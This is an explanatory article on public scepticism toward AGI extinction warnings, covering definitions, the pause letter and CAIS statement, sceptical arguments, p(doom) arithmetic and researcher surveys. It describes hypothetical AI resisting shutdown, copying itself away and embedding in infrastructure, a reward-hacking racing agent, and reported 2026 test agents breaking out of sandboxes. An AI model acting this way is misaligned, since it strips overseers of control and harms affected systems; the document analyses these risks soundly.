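# Public doubt about AGI extinction warnings and trust in the companies that issue them

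## What is claimed, who claims it and who doubts it

Extinction warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements that AI could cause human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size. Philosophers and computer scientists issued them for years before they drew much public attention. Since 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued them too, while their companies, among the few that develop the most capable AI models, have continued to build them. Some researchers reply that the danger is remote or imaginary. Other critics suspect that the warnings serve the companies' interests, and some people accept the warning but still distrust whoever gives it. These disputes mix three questions that have to be answered separately: whether the danger is real, whether the speakers mean what they say, and whether the companies deserve trust.

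### The vocabulary

The warnings mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. No one has managed to define it much more precisely. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could be used almost anywhere human intelligence is needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Legg also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which comes from that company and acknowledges that the field still has no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI.

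The rival definitions of AGI differ considerably. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27% and its successor GPT-5 scores 57%. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) told respondents that AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

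Four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment for *Nature* that AGI has already arrived, Johnson reported for the university. They reason that no single human is good at everything and that current language models already solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are a poor stand-in for flexibility in the real world. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said early in 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", which Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes to mean that it is not here yet. Most of these people could probably agree on what a given model can do. So two people may look at the same software and dismiss the warnings for different reasons, one because they think AGI is decades off and the other because they think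 it is here and nothing terrible has happened.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, which is a stronger notion than AGI. The San Diego group complains that the debate often confuses the two. This matters because the last step of the usual argument for extinction risk depends on superintelligence.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard definition of an existential risk. It is a risk that could either bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or permanently ruin most of the good future that such life could have had. He lists four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature future that is irremediably flawed, and ruin after a good start. Everyday usage is looser. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues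 found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed keeping "existential risk" for extinction. Bostrom's wider sense is still safer for interpreting company leaders' statements, because a leader who speaks of a "catastrophic outcome" has not said that everyone will die.

The same looseness affects p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gathers several estimates: 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. For Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, it gives only his remark that such a catastrophe is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom" and others mean the loss of human control over society. They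 also differ on the time period and on whether they assume that somebody builds AGI at all. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Bostrom had acknowledged in 2013 that no rigorous method yields precise probabilities for speculative scenarios of this kind, but he argued that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. He gave the example of a cave, which is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. A p(doom) is probably best read as a report of how worried someone is.

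### How the argument for extinction runs

Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to disaster. In one, people cause it with AI, by accident or on purpose. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

The other route is the one most writers worry about, and it has more steps. The first is the difficulty of specifying what we want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that he could not eat. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a small-scale case in which an AI agent rewarded for points in a racing game learned to drive in circles collecting them and never finished the race. The second step is a claim that philosophers call instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal, some intermediate goals help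 with it, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping the final goal unchanged. The third is I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine able to improve its own design could get better at doing so, and quickly become far more intelligent than humans.

Suppose people then notice that the system is not doing what they intended, and try to switch it off or change its goal. The system has a reason to resist, because neither outcome serves its current goal. If by then it is also far better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses, their attempt to correct it fails.

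The argument does not require the machine to be malicious or conscious. Every step must be true, however, so a person can accept most of them and still reject the conclusion. The first step is visible in existing systems, while the later ones concern machines whose behaviour nobody has yet observed.

### The pause letter and the CAIS statement

Specialists had long discussed versions of this argument. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell presented one to a wider public. But ChatGPT made AI itself widely known, and in the spring of 2023 two documents, published about ten weeks apart, warned that AI could cause human extinction.

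*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The letter has 31,810 signatures. The institute named the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories, and Elon Musk also signed.

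The second document proposed much less and had more powerful signatories. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that the world should treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, as it does with nuclear war and pandemics. It proposes no pause or law and gives no date or probability. CAIS kept it short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, mentions moving the subject into the "overton window", the range of publicly acceptable opinions.

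Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, as did Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, Microsoft's chief technology officer and two co-founders of xAI, Musk's AI company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader of Meta had signed.

The executives' signatures made the news. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) pointed out that the March letter had demanded significantly more, but without the signatures of executives from the major AI companies. Outsiders had asked the labs to stop in March, whereas the heads of the labs warned about their own product in May and did not propose stopping. This gave reporters a stranger and better story. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction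 from AI*, wrote for the Australian broadcaster ABC that the biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison".

The press coverage also reported distrust. The Los Angeles Times quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called CAIS's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to executives' calls for regulation. It also quoted its own columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that for a man in Altman's position, apocalyptic talk "serves your marketing strategy". The campaigns have continued. A 2025 Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on superintelligence drew 134,015 signatures, and researchers at Anthropic issued a new round of warnings in September 2026.

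### Four kinds of doubt

People who reject the warning reject different parts of it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) was an early attempt to sort them, with headings for those who think the danger is too distant or too uncertain to act on, and those who put other problems first. But Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy oppose the doubters and sort each doubt by the mistake it supposedly contains, which cannot establish whether it is a mistake. It seems fairer to sort doubters by which part of the warning they reject.

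Some doubters think AGI is far off, or too poorly defined for anyone to say how far. The Brookings commentary takes this view and quotes the old comparison, which it credits to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, between fearing AI and fearing overpopulation on Mars. It questions the urgency of the danger but grants that developers must face it eventually. This kind of doubt also goes out of date the fastest. In July 2025 the commentary could still describe progress as slowing and AI agents as nowhere near the level of a human research technician, but neither description fits the systems of late 2026.

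Others expect very capable AI but think people will stay in charge of it. They see AI as a tool and expect engineers to be able to fix any failures as they arise. LeCun argues that developers will build such systems gradually and that countermeasures will keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies. Field found that respondents who expected AIs to have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated.

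The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has made this argument, and so did a *Nature* editorial in 2023. Someone could make it while fully accepting the argument for extinction, but those who make it often doubt the extinction warning too. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for example, called the extinction claim very unlikely and speculative, and also said that it pulls the focus from what matters now.

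Other doubters distrust the people issuing the warnings. They include Merchant, Kantrowitz and, in part, Gebru, who has questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI companies and then warn about AI. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to give less weight to someone's word, but it doesn't weaken their argument. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many academics and others with no product to sell also signed the CAIS statement.

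One person can hold several of these doubts, or hold one only in part. Of Field's 111 respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Only a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole field, but the overlap suggests that it doesn't divide neatly into believers and sceptics.

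### Trust in a company

People can also distrust a company for different reasons. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. The public is in roughly that position with an AI developer. Reviewing earlier research, Mayer and his colleagues found that ability, benevolence and integrity (more plainly, competence, good will and honesty) explain most of what makes a party trustworthy.

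Competence is specific to a task, so a company may be excellent at training models but bad at judging how they will affect society. Good will means wanting to do right by the person who trusts you, apart from any profit motive. Honesty here includes telling the truth, acting in line with what one says, and following principles that the other side finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues were describing trust between two individuals inside an organisation, so applying their scheme to a company and the whole public stretches it. Still, each quality can vary without the others, and a serious lack of any one can destroy trust.

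The pause letter, for example, cites research and the top AI labs' own acknowledgement as evidence that AI may pose profound risks. It also says that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Its signatories were treating the labs as competent and truthful about the danger while refusing to leave it in their hands, and those positions are consistent. Someone could just as consistently think that Altman or Amodei is entirely sincere but wrong.

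### What different kinds of evidence can show

Judging whether the danger is real means weighing the arguments and the technical findings and forecasts behind them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's long-running interview podcast, and compared each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and causation, but seldom about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree on the current state of the technology and that extinction would be bad, but disagree about how fast new abilities will come and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are hardly a representative sample of the field. If the pattern holds more widely, though, facts about today's models will not settle the dispute by themselves, and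 much of it will remain unresolved until the forecasts prove right or wrong.

Surveys of researchers record opinions, so they are indirect evidence about the danger and only as good as the respondents' reasons for those opinions. Their results also depend heavily on who replies and how the questionnaire defines AGI.

Sincerity is harder to establish. The record of statements can show whether a leader gave the same warning before there was money in it, and whether the leader told investors and legislators the same thing. It cannot show private belief because, as Koçak and colleagues caution, the reasoning people express need not be the reasoning that led them to their opinion. Conduct is better evidence when it is a costly signal, meaning an act that demands more sacrifice than someone who did not believe the warning would accept. Signing a one-sentence statement demands very little. Comparing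 a company's promises with what it later did also bears on sincerity, but mostly on trust. Whether a developer keeps its promises does not settle whether it is right about extinction.

Press coverage, opinion polls and experiments provide evidence about the audience for the warnings. Coverage records what people had the chance to hear. Experiments, in which researchers show a warning to some people at random and withhold it from others, can establish whether the warning changed anyone's mind. Polls measure opinion at one moment, and the results depend heavily on whether pollsters name the danger in a prompted question or let people name their own worries. When the Center for AI Safety released its statement in 2023, it cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, which is evidence of American opinion rather than of the threat itself.

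## Arguments against the claim that AGI could end humanity

The argument for extinction depends on every one of its steps, so a critic can refute it by showing that one step fails, without showing that AI is harmless. Answering that objection defends only the step in question and doesn't prove that the danger is real.

### "AGI" has no fixed meaning

In the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller, who works on technology policy at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts" the governance of digital technology. The simplest argument against the term is that a prediction has content only if we could tell whether it had come true. Nobody has agreed on a definition of AGI, or on the threshold at which a system would count, so by this argument a prediction that AGI will arrive by some date, or will kill everyone once it does, has no content.

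Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, develop the complaint in more detail in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They want a definition of AGI to set a goal that is achievable in principle, to be consistent, and to let people measure progress. They think progress towards OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" can't be measured because a tester would need an ever-growing list of jobs. They consider the goal of solving every problem a computer could solve unachievable, because a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each.

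Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI that take an educated adult as the standard contradict themselves, because human intelligence isn't general. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who plays badly by the standard of an ordinary chess program. They say we don't notice how narrow we are because we can't see what we are missing. Hassabis and Musk have objected that this confuses two ideas. They say a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no actual brain has enough of any of them.

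Part of the dispute is philosophical, not just verbal. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the San Diego group's claim that AGI is already here to functionalism, roughly the view that a machine is intelligent if it behaves intelligently enough. People who reject functionalism won't accept any list of abilities, however long, as proof of AGI.

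But the extinction argument doesn't need the term AGI. We can meaningfully ask whether a system that plans, persuades and finds security flaws better than any team of people would be dangerous, even if nobody ever agrees on what AGI means. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt until it exceeds humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful things that humans can't. Their proposal lends some support to this point, since anyone who worries about AGI should worry at least as much about such a system.

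The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for forecasts. If Hassabis thinks AGI could be five years away and the San Diego group thinks it has already arrived, we can't learn much from either date until we know which systems would count. The same is true of a p(doom) that assumes AGI without defining it. Laws could have this problem too, since a company's lawyers could dispute whether a rule that applied "once AGI exists" had taken effect.

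### Current methods cannot produce it

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has the best-known technical case against the warning. Put together from several recent statements, it goes like this:

1. To act sensibly over a long stretch, a system has to predict what the world will be like after each thing it might do.
2. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn mostly by predicting text, which does not teach them enough about the world to do that.
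3. Their mistakes accumulate, so the longer the task, the more likely they are to go wrong.
4. More text and more computing power will cure neither problem.

So current methods will not lead to human-level AI, let alone to something able to overpower us.

LeCun calls the missing part a world model. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that a system that predicts the results of its actions can use those predictions to plan, and that building such a system will take video, audio and scientific data that language-model developers mostly ignore. He called the industry's bet that language models will reach human level "complete BS". Goldfeder and colleagues say a world model should predict a compressed summary of a scene, because the physical world is too detailed and random to forecast pixel by pixel.

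The claim about accumulating mistakes rests on a formula that LeCun showed in a 2024 lecture. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each step, and a task takes *n* steps, the probability of finishing without a mistake is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a model completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that errors are independent of each other and that any error is fatal. A model that runs its own code, sees a test fail and fixes the bug has recovered from an error. The result is also very sensitive to *e*. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the model completes 1,000 steps about 37% of the time.

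Measurements from late 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that this is a barrier. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, gives models tasks that people have also completed, and measures each task's length by how long the people took. On METR's original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November with tasks that would take people far longer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially. If LeCun's formula were right, a model would have to halve its error rate each time the length of task doubled, which at the original pace means cutting it to about an eighth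 every year. So models now make far fewer mistakes, or catch far more of them, and this did not require replacing language models with something else.

The same METR update contains results that fit LeCun's argument. Newsroom America describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. That is much easier when a computer can check the answer than when the task is to choose a promising line of research.

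OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the company's own estimates of how often its agents complete real internal research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that data of this kind discredit the famous charts, including METR's, because benchmark designers pick tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. Naam also finds that the gap between the charts and real work is widening. At a stricter standard of 80% success, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

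Naam seems right that METR's chart doesn't measure how much of anyone's job AI can do. But OpenAI's figures at least doubled in seven months, on messy work, with the kind of model LeCun calls a dead end. Those figures suggest a slower timetable, but they are poor evidence that progress will stop.

In his latest public remarks, made in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that today's AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The software exception matters because AI is itself software, so a language model that could never become superintelligent might still help its makers invent a system that could.

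There are already signs that AI is speeding up AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in charge and used the models mainly as assistants.

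LeCun accepts that human-level AI is possible. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build world models, which are meant to let a system predict the consequences of its actions and plan accordingly. Such a system sounds closer to the machine in the extinction argument than a chatbot does. If LeCun is right about the technology, the danger would come later and from a different design, possibly his own. His reassurance therefore depends on his other belief, that progress will be gradual and engineers will keep control.

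### AI will spread too slowly to take us by surprise

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI is unlikely to cause a sudden, irreversible catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they reason that a technology changes the world when people adopt it, and that adoption is slow because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. This gives people time to notice failures and correct them.

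Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite comparison for AI is electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from it because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Electricity still had large effects, so calling AI a "normal" technology doesn't imply that its effects will be small. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They argue that even a clever system can do only what its position in the world allows, so they would put less effort into perfecting its goals and more into limiting what anyone lets it control.

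This fits much of what has happened so far, and OpenAI's uneven results with its own agents would not surprise them. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, and OpenAI still describes people as central to the work. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests in METR's November update, was not surprised that models fell short on them, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

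But the extinction argument does not depend on ordinary customers adopting AI. A hospital may take ten years to approve an AI system, while a developer can use one in its own research the same day. OpenAI puts its median researcher's use of coding agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. For the heaviest tenth of users it was at least $23,000 a day, and that threshold had more than doubled. This adoption is extremely fast, and it is happening in AI research, where it would matter under the theory of runaway self-improvement. A hostile system that can break into computers also does not need permission to use them.

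Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clearer how much their argument depends on what kind of AI gets built. In late 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. Both sides accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in 2027. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can build strong AGI soon. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect most jobs to change gradually, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a warning before a laboratory accident.

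### People would have many chances to stop it

Someone may accept that a superintelligence could arise and could have goals that conflict with ours, and still think we would be fine. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this view from several popular sources. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, hand over the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it get at weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.
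2. At each of these points people would have the opportunity to stop.

So people can prevent the catastrophe by making sensible decisions along the way.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote of an imaginary all-powerful doomsday computer, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and would protect us much as we have reason to protect the plants that make our oxygen. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that if an AI tried to wipe people out, they would notice and turn off the computers. By 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, though he was worried about people misusing it.

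Swoboda and colleagues give little weight to any opportunity to intervene after a superintelligence exists. Such a system could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, and find unknown flaws in the software that protects weapons and power stations. It would expect an attempt to shut it down and could copy itself elsewhere in advance, or embed itself so deeply in the power grid and the banks that switching it off would cause a disaster.

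Some of this follows from the definition, since a superintelligence that is better than us at nearly everything could get past any obstacle made of people and passwords. But it would still need chip factories and electricity, and Richards and colleagues are right to insist that it would be in trouble if it killed the people who maintain its power supply. It would have to wait until machines could do the maintenance, and people might use that time to respond. Their comparison with plants is not very comforting, though, because we keep plants alive without giving them any say in what we do. A machine that needed us might have good reason to prevent our extinction but no reason to leave us in charge, and permanent loss of control is an existential risk on Bostrom's wider definition.

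The remaining opportunity, which Swoboda and colleagues consider the most promising, is the decision whether to build a dangerous system at all. People would have to recognise that the next system was the dangerous one, which they consider difficult because models have gained abilities that their makers did not predict, and because the tools for looking inside models can produce plausible but wrong explanations. METR describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of its November 2026 update, which adds to the difficulty.

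The other difficulty is getting companies to cooperate. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading lab joined the pause requested in the March 2023 open letter, and they doubt that companies would behave better with more money at stake. In 2026 Amodei called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump disagreed. So rival companies can at least publicly endorse a slowdown, though that falls short of stopping development.

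This argument is a little odd as a form of scepticism, because many of the people who issue extinction warnings would agree with "don't build one", and the pause letter was an attempt to use the kind of opportunity that Pinker and the others describe. The argument is a good answer to fatalism, but people don't always avert the dangers they could. To answer the warning as well, it needs a further reason to believe that governments and companies will take the opportunity.

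### The fault lies with people, not machines

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct what they call the argument from human frailty. On this argument, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings. If so, we can reduce the threat by reducing those failings, which we have good reasons to do anyway. There is therefore little need to spend much effort on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

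Human failings such as ignorance, carelessness, greed and malice can enter at any stage. Designers may use poor training data or fail to foresee how a system will behave. Users may trust it too much or set out to do harm with it. Regulators may be partisan or slow. Sharkey, one of the experts who responded to the CAIS statement in 2023, blamed many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Others expected a slow disaster in which existing problems with AI get worse and no superintelligence ever appears.

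This argument clearly has some merit, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt that human failings explain every route to disaster. Several research groups might each work responsibly, unaware of the others, and produce results that become dangerous only when somebody combines them. A defender can answer that the careless combination and the lack of communication were also human failings. But by that standard, any harm from any technology counts as human failing if one traces the decisions back far enough, so the claim becomes true by definition and no longer helps anyone decide what to do. To make it useful again, someone has to work out which failings would matter most with a very capable AI, which means studying the scenarios that the argument was supposed to let people ignore.

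They raise two further doubts. People learn from accidents with most technologies, but they might get only one attempt with a superintelligence. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of these leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, which is a reason to doubt our collective judgment.

The argument that the danger comes from humans rather than AGI is about who is to blame. The case for extinction already begins with a human limitation, the difficulty of saying what we want. Blaming humans would not make the outcome any less deadly, just as a finding of pilot error is useful but doesn't undo the deaths in a plane crash. The argument does support spending money on better engineering, security and regulation, which would help under nearly every theory of the danger, including the theory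 that there isn't much of one.

### The danger is purely speculative

Many critics find extinction scenarios too remote from anything observed. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, said in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind occasional discussion of science fiction, but thinks it is very harmful when it becomes the main way a society talks about AI. In Seoul, LeCun also dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction.

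Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects a narrower claim, that AI will kill everyone by 2030. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus thinks that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. One can agree with him about the date and still think the extinction argument is sound over a longer period.

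In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents they were testing had found weaknesses in other companies' systems and broken into them. The agents were built from ordinary language models, and the barriers meant to contain them failed. It is now difficult to argue that concern about AI acting outside its makers' control rests only on thought experiments.

LeCun draws a different lesson from the incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what people had asked, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that better design and supervision would have prevented the incidents entirely. This is the argument from human frailty applied to a real case. He may well be right, but his account also describes a system that does what it was asked and breaks into another company along the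 way, which is a fairly good illustration of how hard it is to specify what we want.

The break-ins are weak evidence about extinction. A successful intrusion doesn't show that an agent has lasting goals of its own or would resist correction, let alone that it could hold out against people determined to stop it. The later steps of the extinction argument require all of this and a good deal more. The incidents also don't settle which side explains them better, since either bad engineering or a real tendency to seek forbidden routes to a goal could be expected to produce them. Testing more capable agents after developers repair the test environments would be more informative. LeCun's explanation would be strengthened if those agents stayed inside and weakened if they kept finding ways out of competently built environments.

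### The probabilities have no statistical basis

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction, are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can rest on observed frequencies, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or on a well-tested theory, as when an astronomer works out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Otherwise it rests on somebody's judgment. We have no record of past extinctions by AI and no tested theory of how superintelligences behave, so estimates of p(doom) rest on judgment alone, and nobody can check whether the people making them are good at this kind of judgment.

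All of that seems true, and Hinton more or less admits it, but it doesn't follow that the probability is low. The danger may be real even if nobody has statistics on it. An estimate of 0.01% has no more statistical basis than one of 20%, and someone who tells a government not to worry is also relying on an estimate, without writing it down.

People often estimate the risk from AI by splitting the argument for it into premises, assigning each a probability and multiplying. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this with six premises and arrived at about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. As a simpler example, suppose AI will cause extinction only if four things are true: somebody builds AI far more capable than people, it pursues goals its makers did not intend, people fail to correct it or switch it off, and everyone dies as a result. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true and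 they are independent, the probability of all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 80% each, it is about 41%.

So if one person gives each premise a 50% chance and another gives each an 80% chance, their final estimates differ by more than a factor of six. Either figure is reasonable for a premise such as whether developers will ever build such a system, and we currently have no data that could show which is closer. The final estimate is therefore no more reliable than the guesses multiplied to produce it.

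The assumption of independence matters just as much. Two premises are independent if learning that one is true would not change your estimate of the other. That is implausible here. If a system did turn out to be far more capable than people, we should think it more likely that people would fail to switch it off. When premises tend to be true together, the probability of all four is higher than the simple product, and when the truth of one makes another less likely, it can be lower. The limits are surprisingly wide:

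| Probability of each premise | All four, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 41% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 66% | 60% | 90% |

The proper method is to estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Someone might give the first of four premises a 50% chance and each of the others 90%. The probability that all four are true is then about 36%, compared with about 6% if the person cautiously gives each one 50%.

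The result also depends on how many premises the person doing the calculation chooses. Eight steps at 80% give about 17%, where four gave 41%, so a sceptic can make almost any conclusion look improbable by splitting the argument into enough steps. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors uses the same multiplication and has the same weakness, because it treats every step as a separate chance to fail and allows for no recovery. Believers can raise the result by adding routes to catastrophe. For example, people might also cause one by misusing AI, and two independent routes at 6% each give a combined probability of about 12%.

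If Yampolskiy's 99.99% depended on four independent premises, each would have to be about 99.9975% certain, which is more confidence than most people can justify about anything in the future. A figure that high makes more sense for someone who believes that many separate routes lead to disaster and that people would have to block all of them indefinitely. That is a different argument from the four-step one, so a critic would have to answer it differently.

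## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys of AI researchers are evidence against claims made on both sides, that hardly anyone who works on AI takes extinction seriously and that the whole field expects it. They can't show whether a p(doom) is right, only how many researchers would give one and how high it would be. The results also vary a lot with who replies and exactly what is asked.

### What AI Impacts asked 2,778 authors

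AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of its largest round, held in October 2023. The team emailed people who had published the previous year at five leading conferences or in a leading journal, and offered them $50, or an equivalent donation, for completing the survey. The emails reached 18,459 working addresses and drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

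Nearly every respondent answered two questions about the worst outcomes. In one, they assumed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter condition than most definitions of AGI. They then divided 100% probability among possible long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question, which had three randomly assigned versions, was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

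| Outcome in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run result of such machines is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the bad outcome a chance of at least 10%.

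In the last row of the table, people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than people asked about extinction from AI by any route. This is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The same thing happened in 2022. Perhaps a disaster is easier to imagine once people are told how it could happen. The answers are too imprecise for the difference between 5% and 10% to mean much.

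About 68% of these respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about other people's concerns over future risks from AI, and 55% of those asked attributed the concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. So a researcher can think the public is confused about AI and still see a small but real chance of catastrophe.

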